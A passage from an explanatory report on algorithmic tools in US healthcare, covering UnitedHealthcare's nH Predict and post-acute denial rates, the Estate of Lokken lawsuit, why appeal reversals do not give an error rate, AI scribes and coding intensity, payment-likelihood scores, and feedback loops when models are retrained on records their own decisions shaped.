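and with four reviews it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. The software has not denied anything in either case, but a schedule with more reviews nearly doubles the risk.

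The timing of the denial in the 2019 case is suspicious, but it does not show how the decision was made. The physician might have followed the forecast, or the coordinator might have scheduled a review for that day and the physician might have judged the case independently. The forecast might also have been right. A better test would be whether, among patients with similar records, those with shorter forecasts lost coverage earlier.

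A forecast based on similar patients is also a poor guide to when one person should leave. If 16.6 days was the midpoint for those patients, half of them stayed longer. Some may have left because their insurer stopped paying, so the length of their stays is an imperfect measure of how much care they needed.

### Denial rates from 2019 to 2022

The Senate subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. Together the three companies covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The table gives the share of prior authorization requests that each insurer initially denied. The subcommittee published the rates for each type of facility and UnitedHealthcare's combined rates. The combined rates for Humana and CVS are calculated from the subcommittee's figures.

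| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| **UnitedHealthcare, combined** | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
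| Humana, inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Humana, long-term acute care | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| **Humana, combined** | 20.7% | 20.2% | 22.1% | 24.6% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS, inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS, long-term acute care | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |
| **CVS, combined** | 24.1% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 25.9% |

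UnitedHealthcare's denials increased much faster than the others', but its combined rate in 2022 was still slightly below theirs. It started from a very low rate for skilled nursing facilities, which account for most requests. The public could not easily have noticed the change, because UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022.

CVS's rate was fairly stable, but the company required approval more often. The number of post-acute requests it reviewed rose by 57.5%, while its membership grew by about 40%.

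These figures come from the companies themselves and are probably reliable as counts, but they do not show which denials were wrong. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff interpreted the figures more harshly than they alone require, but concern about these denials is bipartisan. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, describes later letters that Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent to the same three insurers after new federal Inspector General reports on denials of post-acute care.

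### Did nH Predict cause the increase?

In March 2026, a federal magistrate judge wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) that UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denial rate "more than doubled" after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rate rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, a 2.6-fold increase. The judge was deciding which documents the company had to hand over and did not rule on what caused the increase.

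UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose between 2019 and 2022 because the insurer became stricter at all three types of facility, not because the mix of requests changed. If it had kept its 2019 denial rate for each type, the requests it received in 2022 would have produced a combined rate of 8.7%, the same as in 2019.

There is some reason to suspect that nH Predict contributed to the increase in denials. The largest relative increase was at skilled nursing facilities, where denials became nine times as common, and naviHealth was attaching the tool's reports to referred requests for those facilities at the time. The subcommittee also cites news reports that UnitedHealthcare set performance goals that pushed staff to follow the algorithm's recommendations.

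However, denials also rose where naviHealth did not use the tool. Multiplying denial rates by the number of requests shows that UnitedHealthcare issued roughly 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019. About 60% of the increase came from skilled nursing facilities and 40% from rehabilitation facilities and long-term hospitals. One of the naviHealth managers swore that the company does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, and the judge found that the plaintiffs had offered no evidence to the contrary. naviHealth did review requests for them, so its arrival could have raised denials for all three types of facility through stricter staff or policies, with or without the algorithm.

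Humana's figures also don't fit a simple explanation. The company had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was lower in 2022 than in 2019. Its denial rate for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it had trained reviewers in how to evaluate and deny those requests. The subcommittee could not establish how much Humana used predictive software in its denials. Humana may have used naviHealth differently from UnitedHealthcare, so the comparison between the two insurers is only suggestive.

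Several other things changed in the same period. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a separate program, the "HCE Auto Authorization Model", and denials increased in the test, according to minutes of an internal meeting. In April 2021 a committee at the company approved another tool, which points reviewers to relevant evidence in a patient's file. The pandemic also disrupted hospitals and temporarily loosened some admission rules.

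The starting date is also unclear. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began some post-acute work for it in July 2019, while the subcommittee describes a transfer of post-acute services in 2021 and calls 2022 the first full year under naviHealth. If the 2021 transfer is the relevant start, the skilled nursing rate had already nearly tripled by then, from 1.4% to 4.1%.

A more basic problem with using these figures to judge nH Predict is that they count refused requests for admission, while care coordinators use the tool mainly after a patient has been admitted. An insurer could end thousands of stays too early without changing any number in the table.

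It is reasonable to conclude that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter and that naviHealth may well have been part of the reason, but the evidence does not isolate the algorithm's effect. It would help to compare denial rates for skilled nursing facilities just before and just after May 2023, when naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports on admission requests. However, the federal pandemic emergency ended in the same month, which could also have affected denial rates.

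### Software that can only approve

The three insurers told the subcommittee that their automated systems could approve requests but not deny them. This is an important safeguard, but the software still affects which requests are denied, because every request it does not approve goes to a person who can deny it.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and its reviewers deny 20% of the ones they see, regardless of how many the software approves. If the software approves 600, reviewers see the other 400 and deny 80. If the insurer raises its threshold for automatic approval so that the software approves only 400, reviewers see 600 and deny 120. Raising the threshold leads to 40 more denials, even though a person makes every denial.

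In rough outline, UnitedHealthcare's authorization model sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those it would hold for review. Its criteria included how often the insurer already denied that service, the potential for "Fraud, Waste and Abuse" and how much staff time an automatic approval would save. A service with a history of denials was therefore probably more likely to go to a reviewer, whether or not the earlier denials had been correct.

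According to the minutes, reviewers using the model worked faster and denied more because it helped them find evidence they had previously missed. This may be true, since a reviewer with 200 pages of records could easily overlook a note that the patient can walk unaided. But better searching could also turn up reasons to approve, and the insurer was checking its own results. An independent doctor would need to review a sample of the additional denials to find out whether they were justified.

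CVS tested a model it had built to "Maximize Approvals" and found that the model approved too many requests that the company thought should be denied. CVS called these approvals mistakes, and in testing they were ten times as common for post-acute care as for hospital admissions. The subcommittee's evidence shows that the approvals differed from what CVS wanted, but not whether they were mistakes under Medicare's rules.

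In a 2019 presentation, CVS estimated that it had saved more than $660 million the year before by denying requests for inpatient facilities. In 2022 it gave lower priority to a plan to require fewer authorizations, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". It also introduced an AI program to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities, and at first expected the program to save about $4 million a year. Seven months later, it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

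Reviewers at CVS could see what the automated tools had recommended, but CVS says it did not tell them to read the recommendations or base decisions on them. It is hard to know how much the recommendations affected decisions, since a reviewer might treat one as a reason to look more carefully or as a reason not to.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The main legal test of nH Predict is a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 by patients and the estates of deceased patients. They want to represent all members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who have lost benefits because of the tool since November 2019. The court has not yet decided whether to allow this.

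In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions, but the plaintiffs allege that nH Predict made them instead.

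To win on this narrow question, the plaintiffs don't have to prove that any particular denial was medically wrong, and proving that UnitedHealth's physicians wrongly denied care to many people would not be enough by itself.

In the March 2026 order, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected much of UnitedHealth's argument for limiting the documents it had to produce. The company must hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgment. It must also produce documents about the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, its AI Review Board's oversight of the tool, and government investigations into its use of AI in post-acute claims. For 300 members of the proposed group, it must identify the physicians and coordinators involved in ending coverage.

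The order also covers how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators. UnitedHealth had argued that this was irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny care. But coordinators decide which cases reach a physician, so a length-of-stay target could affect denials even if no one pressured the physicians.

The judge did not order the company to hand over the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs can find out what managers told staff about the tool, but they will have difficulty testing it. Researchers tested the triage models by changing one detail in a patient's record and seeing how the output changed, which the plaintiffs cannot do without access to nH Predict.

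UnitedHealth still denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the judge left that dispute for later. The company originally had 21 days to produce the documents. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the judge gave the company another month after its lawyers cited the volume of data and records going back nearly nine years.

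In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say that members overpaid for their insurance because they would not have paid the same premiums if they had known how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. UnitedHealth wanted to raise the "filed-rate" defence, which can block damages claims that challenge prices a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had waited too long to raise it.

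The judge allowed the new defence on September 1, 2026 (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Three days later, UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), which denies any liability to the plaintiffs.

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to proceed as a group and set December 2027 as the deadline for the case to be ready for trial. In September the judge extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the other dates, so the schedule may slip. A ruling on what nH Predict did is probably at least a year away.

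### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

The lawsuit is best known for alleging that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that social media posts presented the allegation as breaking news in September 2026. The figure appears to be based on how often denials are reversed on appeal, which differs from how often denials are wrong.

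Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests. Patients appeal 100 of the denials and win 80 of the appeals. If every appeal ruling is correct, at least 80 denials were wrong and at least 20 were right. The other 900 could all have been right or all have been wrong. In general, if *D* is the number of denials, *A* the number of appeals and *R* the number of reversals, then the number of wrong denials *W* satisfies

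*R* ≤ *W* ≤ *R* + (*D* − *A*).

Here that means between 80 and 980 wrong denials, an error rate anywhere from 8% to 98%. The reversal rate is 80% throughout.

Which end of the range is closer to the truth depends on who appeals. If doctors help patients appeal only when the case is strong, the unchallenged denials are probably more often justified than the appealed ones. But patients may also give up on strong cases because they are ill, have no help or don't know they can appeal. Medicare Advantage members appealed fewer than 10% of denied prior authorization requests in 2022, so the real range is about as wide as the one in the example.

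Appeal rulings are not always correct, and a reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. A hospital might send an incomplete file and add the missing test results on appeal. The first denial could have been reasonable given the evidence submitted, even though the patient was entitled to the care all along.

A random sample of denials avoids the bias that arises because only some patients appeal. The Inspector General of the US health department reviewed a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had denied in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure is compatible with a high reversal rate on appeal. In the example, if about 6% of the 900 unchallenged denials were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 13%, even though patients won 80% of their appeals. The audit covered many insurers and kinds of care, and it does not give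 an error rate for nH Predict.

Reversal rates are also easy to improve without treating patients better. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff met to discuss using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. The subcommittee quotes an email in which a director described the aim as "making the correct decision early". If such a model correctly identified the 80 successful appeals in the example, the insurer could approve those requests at the start. That would help 80 people and leave 920 denials, 20 appeals and no reversals, but up to 900 of the remaining denials could still be wrong. The emails show that staff discussed the idea, but not that the company built the model.

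### The insurers' case

Insurers argue that someone has to check whether expensive care is necessary. UnitedHealth points out in its court filing that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that federal regulators accept prior authorization as a way to reduce inappropriate care. Hospitals and nursing facilities also have a financial interest in the decision when they earn money from a stay.

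Some evidence suggests that less post-acute care can be harmless. The subcommittee acknowledges studies in which Medicare Advantage patients used less of it than patients in traditional Medicare but did as well or better, for example by returning to hospital less often. Most of this research uses data from 2018 or earlier, before the rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials. It supports the view that some stays are unnecessary, but it does not show that the stays insurers denied in 2022 were unnecessary.

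Insurers also face complaints that they approve too much. *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* (Emerson, 2026) describes an October 2026 lawsuit in which six employers allege that UnitedHealth approved improper claims and charged undisclosed fees. These employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire UnitedHealth to run the plans, so loose review can cost them money. The allegations are unproven and are not evidence about AI.

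Faster review is easier to justify for approvals than for denials. A patient whose insurer immediately approves a nursing facility does not have to spend extra days in the hospital waiting for an answer. In UnitedHealthcare's internal tests, its evidence-finding tool saved reviewers six to ten minutes per request. Reviewers could use that time to answer more patients promptly or examine difficult cases more carefully, but the insurer could also employ fewer reviewers. The company's authorization model also made review faster, but this came with more denials.

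Finally, insurers say that physicians make the decisions that matter. UnitedHealth says that new medical directors at naviHealth get eight to twelve weeks of training, and it has offered documents to show that their pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny. If so, that removes one obvious incentive. The subcommittee worried more about informal pressure on staff to follow the software, which might not appear in a pay policy or in the program's code. Some states now require a clinician to review denials, but that requirement alone does not determine how freely the clinician can disagree.

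The Inspector General's audit partly supports insurers, since reviewers found no coverage error in 87% of the sampled denials. But the other 13% would amount to almost 85,000 wrongly denied requests across Medicare Advantage in 2019. The auditors found that post-acute care was one of the areas most prone to these mistakes, often because an insurer had claimed that a cheaper setting would be enough.

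## Hospital coding, billing and debt collection

After a patient receives care that an insurer has approved, the hospital's billing software affects how much the insurer pays and how much the patient owes. An unpaid bill can make the patient's next appointment harder to get.

### From the doctor's note to the patient's balance

During a doctor's visit, a program called an "ambient scribe" can listen to the conversation and draft a note, which the doctor edits and signs. Other software suggests codes for the patient's diagnoses and for the visit itself, which American doctors bill at one of five levels depending on its complexity or length. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (Nassar, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Oracle that picks the level. Its accuracy exceeded a commercial product's by more than 36% on real cases curated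 by experts.

Before the hospital sends the claim, another model may estimate the chance that the insurer will refuse to pay, so that staff can add a missing test result or correct a code. The model predicts the insurer's decision, so it can flag a valid claim just because the insurer often refuses claims of that kind. If the insurer does refuse, generative AI can draft the appeal.

The insurer pays its share and the patient owes the rest. If the patient doesn't pay, the billing office can use a payment-likelihood score to help decide whether to send a reminder, offer a payment plan or pass the debt to a collector.

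Insurers mostly pay a set amount for a hospital stay, which depends on the patient's "diagnosis-related group". A secondary diagnosis such as anaemia can move the stay into a group with a higher payment. Software that searches the chart for such diagnoses can therefore raise the payment even if the treatment was the same.

### Coding intensity

Coding intensity is a measure of how many conditions a hospital or doctor records for similar patients, and how costly those conditions are. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, explain that the incentive to code more intensively depends on the payment arrangement. When an insurer pays for each visit, the clinic earns more by coding the visit at a higher level. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays insurers more for members with more recorded diagnoses, so the insurer gains, and the clinic benefits only if its contract entitles it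 to a share.

Higher intensity is not necessarily wrong. Busy doctors often leave out long-standing conditions or understate how complicated a decision was. Upcoding, in the sense critics usually intend, means billing for more than the patient's condition and care justify. A rise in complex claims can therefore have three ingredients:

rise in complex claims = sicker patients + real conditions that doctors used to leave out + unsupported codes

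Insurers' claims data show only the total. To separate its parts, an auditor has to compare the codes with the patient's chart and, ideally, the chart with what happened during the visit.

The same clinical note can be coded in quite different ways that all pass a careful audit. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams that had coded the same 110 notes. Of the codes that either team used, 73% appeared on both lists. Agreement rose only to 77% after clinical auditors removed the codes they considered indefensible. For one patient with constipation, the auditor accepted every code from both teams, although their lists had no codes in common. One team had recorded the patient's quadriplegia, and the other had recorded a missing vaccination.

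Much of the disagreement seems to be about policy, such as whether to code only the main complaint or every problem in the record. Shing and colleagues wrote such policies into a language model's instructions. When they used the most aggressive setting throughout, the model's agreement with human coders fell by 10 to 21 points on a 100-point scale on all five datasets. A hospital could probably raise its bills by editing a paragraph of a prompt, and many of the extra codes would pass an audit. However, the experiment measured agreement, not payments, and it is not evidence that any hospital has done this.

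### Scribes and clinic visits

The better studies measure "relative value units", which American health systems use to price doctors' work. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) used data from 1.2 million visits at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare how billing changed for 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe and 867 who did not. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week, worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. They saw 0.8 more patients a week and billed slightly more per visit. Insurers did not deny a larger share of their claims.

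The physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so the adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways. Holmgren and colleagues also could not tell whether the extra billing per visit came from more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) was better designed to test cause and effect. A hospital network gave 1,868 physicians access to an AI scribe called Abridge at different times, without telling them the dates in advance. Access raised billed work by about 35 units a month. The paper reports this as a 21% increase, but it is 15% of the paper's starting level of 226.8 units.

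The paper's explanation does not fully account for the increase either. Physicians had five or six extra visits a month and about three more visits at levels 4 and 5. Even if all six extra visits were level 5, at 2.8 units each, and three other visits moved from level 3 to level 5, gaining 1.5 units each, they would add only about 21 units. Something else, perhaps procedures, must account for the remaining 14, or one of the estimates is wrong.

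Aslim and colleagues conclude that the shift to higher billing levels reflects care that physicians actually delivered. That could be right, since a doctor who spends less time typing can take on harder cases. But they did not check the bills against the charts, so the study supports this explanation much less strongly than it supports the finding that billing rose.

Simple comparisons over time exaggerate how much AI scribes raise billing levels. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* covers six health systems that adopted scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. But scribes became common only late in that period, the billing rules changed in 2021, and the study had no comparison group.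 The share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 also rose in physicians' offices generally, from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023.

An auditor checking for upcoding by AI scribes a year after a visit may have only the note that the AI drafted. Trilliant Health argues that such upcoding would be easy to catch because the software creates a digital record of every conversation, but the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps recordings and transcripts for 30 days. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warns in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) that the accuracy of these tools may be hard to verify and that some do not store recordings at all.

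### Blue Cross's figures for hospital stays

Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers have published the largest estimates for hospitals. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed the insurers' commercial claims from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where complex coding grew fastest, the share of stays coded as complex rose by 13 percentage points, from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with 4.2 points at other hospitals. Inpatient costs per member grew by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and the researchers attribute roughly a fifth of that growth to coding.

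To see whether patients were really sicker, they looked at anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, which doctors often treat with a transfusion.

| | Anaemia code, spring 2022 | Anaemia code, early 2025 | Transfusion, spring 2022 | Transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where anaemia coding grew by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

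Anaemia diagnoses tripled at the fast-growing hospitals, while transfusions rose by only 0.4 percentage points. This suggests that coding changed much more than patients did. It is weaker evidence that the new codes were false, because doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron instead of a transfusion. The fast-growing hospitals also started well below the others, so they may have been missing real cases. Catching up would account for about half of their increase, but they went far past that level.

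The most direct evidence of unsupported codes is an insurer's audit of one hospital system, where the share of maternity stays with the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. The insurer had money at stake and had picked an extreme outlier, so the result should not be applied to other hospitals.

These findings do not isolate the effect of AI, because the researchers grouped hospitals by how fast their coding grew, not by whether they used AI, and inferred the link from timing. Coding intensity was also rising before these tools existed. Wennberg and colleagues cite a federal Inspector General's finding that hospitals increasingly billed Medicare for the most severe categories between 2014 and 2019. A more informative study would compare hospitals before and after they installed coding software with hospitals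 that had not yet installed it.

The national estimates have the same weakness. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* estimates that AI-enabled coding may have added $663 million to the cost of inpatient care and $1.67 billion or more to the cost of outpatient care, over a period of about three years according to HFMA (2026). In September 2026, the association estimated in another analysis that increasingly complex coding had cost its member insurers $942 million between 2023 and 2025. About 70% of that came from secondary diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The association noted that software can find some of these diagnoses from a single laboratory value.

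Razia Hashmi, a vice president at the association, accepts that correct coding may explain some of the increase but thinks upcoding is more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Software vendors reply that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

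Hospitals say their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill a hospital's patients are. However, the index is an average over the same diagnosis-related groups that determine payment, so more intensive coding raises it too. The association also mentions an ageing population, but ageing is a poor explanation for the rise in anaemia among women giving birth.

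### Automated claims against automated denials

Insurers have responded with their own software. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically paying for many level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower unless the records clearly supported the higher level, according to Dai and colleagues. Clinics can then use AI to write more detailed notes and appeals, which gives insurers more to review.

The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) argues that the contest between insurers and providers raises activity without lowering costs. The report is based on a closed workshop with insurers, health systems and technology companies. Participants described "bot wars" over prior authorization, in which each side's software keeps sending the other more messages. The report estimates that one round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30.

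The argument is easy to check with arithmetic. Suppose a round costs the two sides $75 together and a request takes two rounds, for a total of $150. If AI cuts the cost of a round by 30%, to $52.50, but requests now take three rounds, the total is $157.50. In general, if AI cuts the cost per round by a fraction *s*, the saving disappears once the number of rounds has grown by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s*).

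For a 30% cut, that is about 43% more rounds.

However, the report does not compare the number of rounds before and after anyone adopted AI, so the evidence for bot wars comes only from what participants said. Some data point the other way. At the University of California, San Francisco, scribes did not lead to more denied claims, but the data ended in April 2025, before Cigna's policy began. The institute also mentions a pilot by Optum Rx and the Cleveland Clinic that reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials caused by missing information. These are the companies' own figures, but they suggest that automation can reduce the back-and-forth when a clinic learns the insurer's requirements before submitting a request.

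The institute's other claim, that AI raises what insurers pay for visits, has better support. Its director, Caroline Pearson, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes increase coding intensity. The San Francisco and Abridge studies also found more billing, though partly because doctors saw more patients. The size of the effect is less certain. The institute quotes a gain of $1,004 per provider per month, from a report on one vendor's customers, while the San Francisco figure works out at about $254 a month.

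The institute probably also understates the benefit to doctors. It says scribes save each physician about two hours a year. A study of 8,581 clinicians, summarized in HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time*, found that they save 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, or an hour a week for a doctor with 30 hours of appointments. *Why AI may be making your administrative burden worse* (Shryock, 2026) reports that at Mass General Brigham in Boston, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 52.6% to 30.7% within 84 days of getting scribes. If fewer doctors quit as a result, health systems could save money that these billing studies do not count, a possibility that the researcher Hannah Neprash raises in an interview with NIHCM.

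Clinics that don't use AI could lose money when insurers respond to AI-assisted billing. If an insurer cuts payments for all high-level visits because AI scribes have made them more common, a small rural practice whose clinicians still type their own notes will be paid less, even though it never gained from the scribes. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict automated payment cuts of this kind.

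### How a higher code reaches the patient

Neighbouring visit levels can differ in price by $10 to $40, according to Trilliant Health. A patient who has not yet met the deductible, the amount a member pays each year before insurance contributes, would owe the full difference. With 20% coinsurance, the patient would owe $2 to $8. Patients also pay indirectly when insurers raise premiums to cover higher bills.

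A large hospital debt may keep people from seeing a doctor. American hospitals must screen and stabilize emergency patients whether or not they can pay. Before a planned operation, however, a hospital can ask for a deposit, and patients who cannot afford it may postpone the operation. People who already owe a hospital money may also avoid care because they fear another bill or a call from a collector.

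These effects come from billing practices much older than AI. The scribe and coding studies measure bills, visits and denials, but do not track which patients later went without care. Software that raises bills will probably make some people avoid treatment, but how many depends on how much of the increase reaches patients and how hospitals collect it.

### Payment scores and charity care

A payment-likelihood model is trained on past accounts, typically to predict whether the patient paid, which is a poor proxy for whether the patient could afford to. Two patients might both have a 20% predicted chance of paying, one because he has lost his job and the other because she is well off and disputes the bill. A third patient might have a 90% predicted chance and skip her medication to pay the bill.

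As with no-show scores, a hospital can respond to a low payment score by calling to offer help or by making access harder, for example by demanding a deposit before the next appointment. If it only wants to maximize revenue, it will tend to call the patients where a call adds the most expected revenue. Suppose two patients each owe $1,000, and a call raises the chance of payment from 50% to 60% for one and from 5% to 7% for the other, who is poorer. The first call adds $100 in expected revenue and the second adds $20, so the poorer patient is less likely to hear from anyone who could mention financial help.

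Patients who cannot afford hospital care can often get it free or at a discount, which is called charity care. Nonprofit hospitals in the United States must have a written charity care policy and make reasonable efforts to find out whether a patient qualifies before they sue, report the debt to a credit bureau, or refuse non-emergency care over an old bill. But patients often have to know about the policy, fill in a form and send proof of income, which is hard for someone who is ill.

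Automatic screening can identify patients who qualify for free care without requiring them to apply. The software estimates a patient's income and household size from sources such as credit records and public data, and compares the result with the hospital's eligibility limits. Suppose 300 patients with unpaid bills qualify for free care, but only 100 of them apply. If the software correctly identifies 240 of the 300 and the hospital cancels their bills, at least 140 more people get the help they were entitled to.

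The other 60 could be worse off if the hospital assumes that anyone the software did not flag can pay. They might include a woman whose records still show the salary from a job she lost last month, or a recent immigrant with no credit history. The hospital can avoid this by using the software only to approve people and asking everyone else to apply before it sends their bills to a collector.

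## How these systems shape the data they learn from

Suppose the hospital that screens patients for charity care retrains its software a few years later on records of who received free care. The 240 patients the software found will appear as eligible. Those it missed will appear as ineligible unless they applied on their own, so the new version will probably miss the same kinds of people.

Hospitals and insurers have good reason to retrain their models, because patients and medical practice change. Retraining is risky when the old model's decisions have affected the records the new one learns from. This can happen when a clinic overbooks patients, an insurer refuses care, or a forecast helps decide how long someone stays in a nursing facility.

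### Overbooked patients and later no-shows

If a wait in a shared slot discourages a patient from coming back, she misses more visits, her score rises and the clinic overbooks her again. Samorani and colleagues suggested in an early abstract that bad experiences might increase no-shows in this way, but they did not measure the effect.

To see how the loop could widen a gap, suppose that a group's no-show rate next year equals this year's rate plus 0.05 times the share of its patients whom the clinic overbooks. Group A starts with a no-show rate of 30% and has 40% of its patients overbooked. Group B starts at 20% and has 10% overbooked. A year later the rates are

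A: 30% + 0.05 × 40% = 32%

B: 20% + 0.05 × 10% = 20.5%

and the gap has grown from 10 to 11.5 percentage points.

The 0.05 is only illustrative, and means that overbooking everyone in a group would raise the group's no-show rate by five percentage points. Nguyen's undergraduate thesis, *Exploring the Association Between Patient Waiting Time, No-Shows and Overbooking Strategy* (2017), simulated this loop. Nguyen had to assume how patients react to waiting, knowing of no observational study that had measured it.

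Some indirect evidence comes from *Longer Appointment Duration Reduces Future Missed Appointments in Safety-Net Clinics* (2025), which followed 28,090 patients at a network of Texas clinics that mainly serve people with low incomes. Patients whose last visit was scheduled to last about 15 minutes longer had 10% lower odds of missing the next one, equivalent to a drop from a 30% chance to about 28%. If overbooking leaves doctors less time for each patient, it could raise the odds of missed appointments by a similar amount. But the study measured the scheduled length of visits, not time in the waiting room, and patients who get long appointments may differ from others in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

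Overbooking could also reduce no-shows, because it gives some patients an earlier date. *Effects of Rescheduling on Patient No-Show Behavior in Outpatient Clinics* estimates that getting an appointment a week sooner lowers a new patient's no-show probability by 1.3 percentage points, with little effect on follow-up patients. If each additional week had the same effect, an appointment four weeks sooner would lower the probability by about five points, enough to cancel the illustrative harm. *An innovative model of access and triage to reduce waiting* reports that attendance at first appointments rose from 59% to 71% at an epilepsy clinic that changed its booking system to cut waits, although this was a before-and-after comparison.

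So the true coefficient could be positive for established patients, who gain little from an earlier date, and negative for new ones. A clinic could test this by overbooking a random half of patients with similar scores and comparing how often the two halves miss later visits. It would need about 1,400 patients in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed visits from 30% to 35%.

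If a long wait leads a patient to miss an appointment, the absence can have a lasting effect on her no-show score. *Characterising the nationwide burden and predictors of unkept outpatient appointments* analysed models for the National Health Service in England. On average, the time since a patient's last missed appointment accounted for 25% of the models' predictive value, and the number missed in the past year accounted for another 13%.

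### Refused care and missing outcomes

When an insurer refuses to pay for a rehabilitation stay and the patient goes home, nobody can record whether the stay would have helped. The insurer has outcome data only for the stays it approved.

When an insurer trains software on its own records, wrong refusals tend to last longer than wrong approvals, because the records don't show how refused patients would have fared with treatment. Suppose the software approves rehabilitation for a type of patient only if at least half of past stays enabled such patients to live independently. Among stroke patients over 85, the figure was 8 out of 20, so the insurer starts refusing them all. Three years later, a better therapy would help 14 out of 20, but there have been no new stays to show this, so retraining on the insurer's records gives the same answer. If the insurer had instead approved a type of patient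 who did not benefit, the failures would be in its records and the next version of the software could correct the rule.

Some refused patients still appear in the data because they win an appeal or pay for the care themselves, but they do not represent the rest well.

Past denials can also directly affect later decisions. UnitedHealthcare's authorization model used how often the company had already denied a service, so more denials could send more requests to reviewers, who might deny more of them. But the Senate investigation does not show that the company updated the model with those later denials.

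To confirm that refusals are hiding benefits, researchers would need to know what happened to the people refused. They could look up those patients in hospital and death records, or persuade the insurer to approve a random sample. The Inspector General's audit does not answer this question, because it checked requests against the coverage rules and did not track how the patients fared.

### Discharge dates that come true

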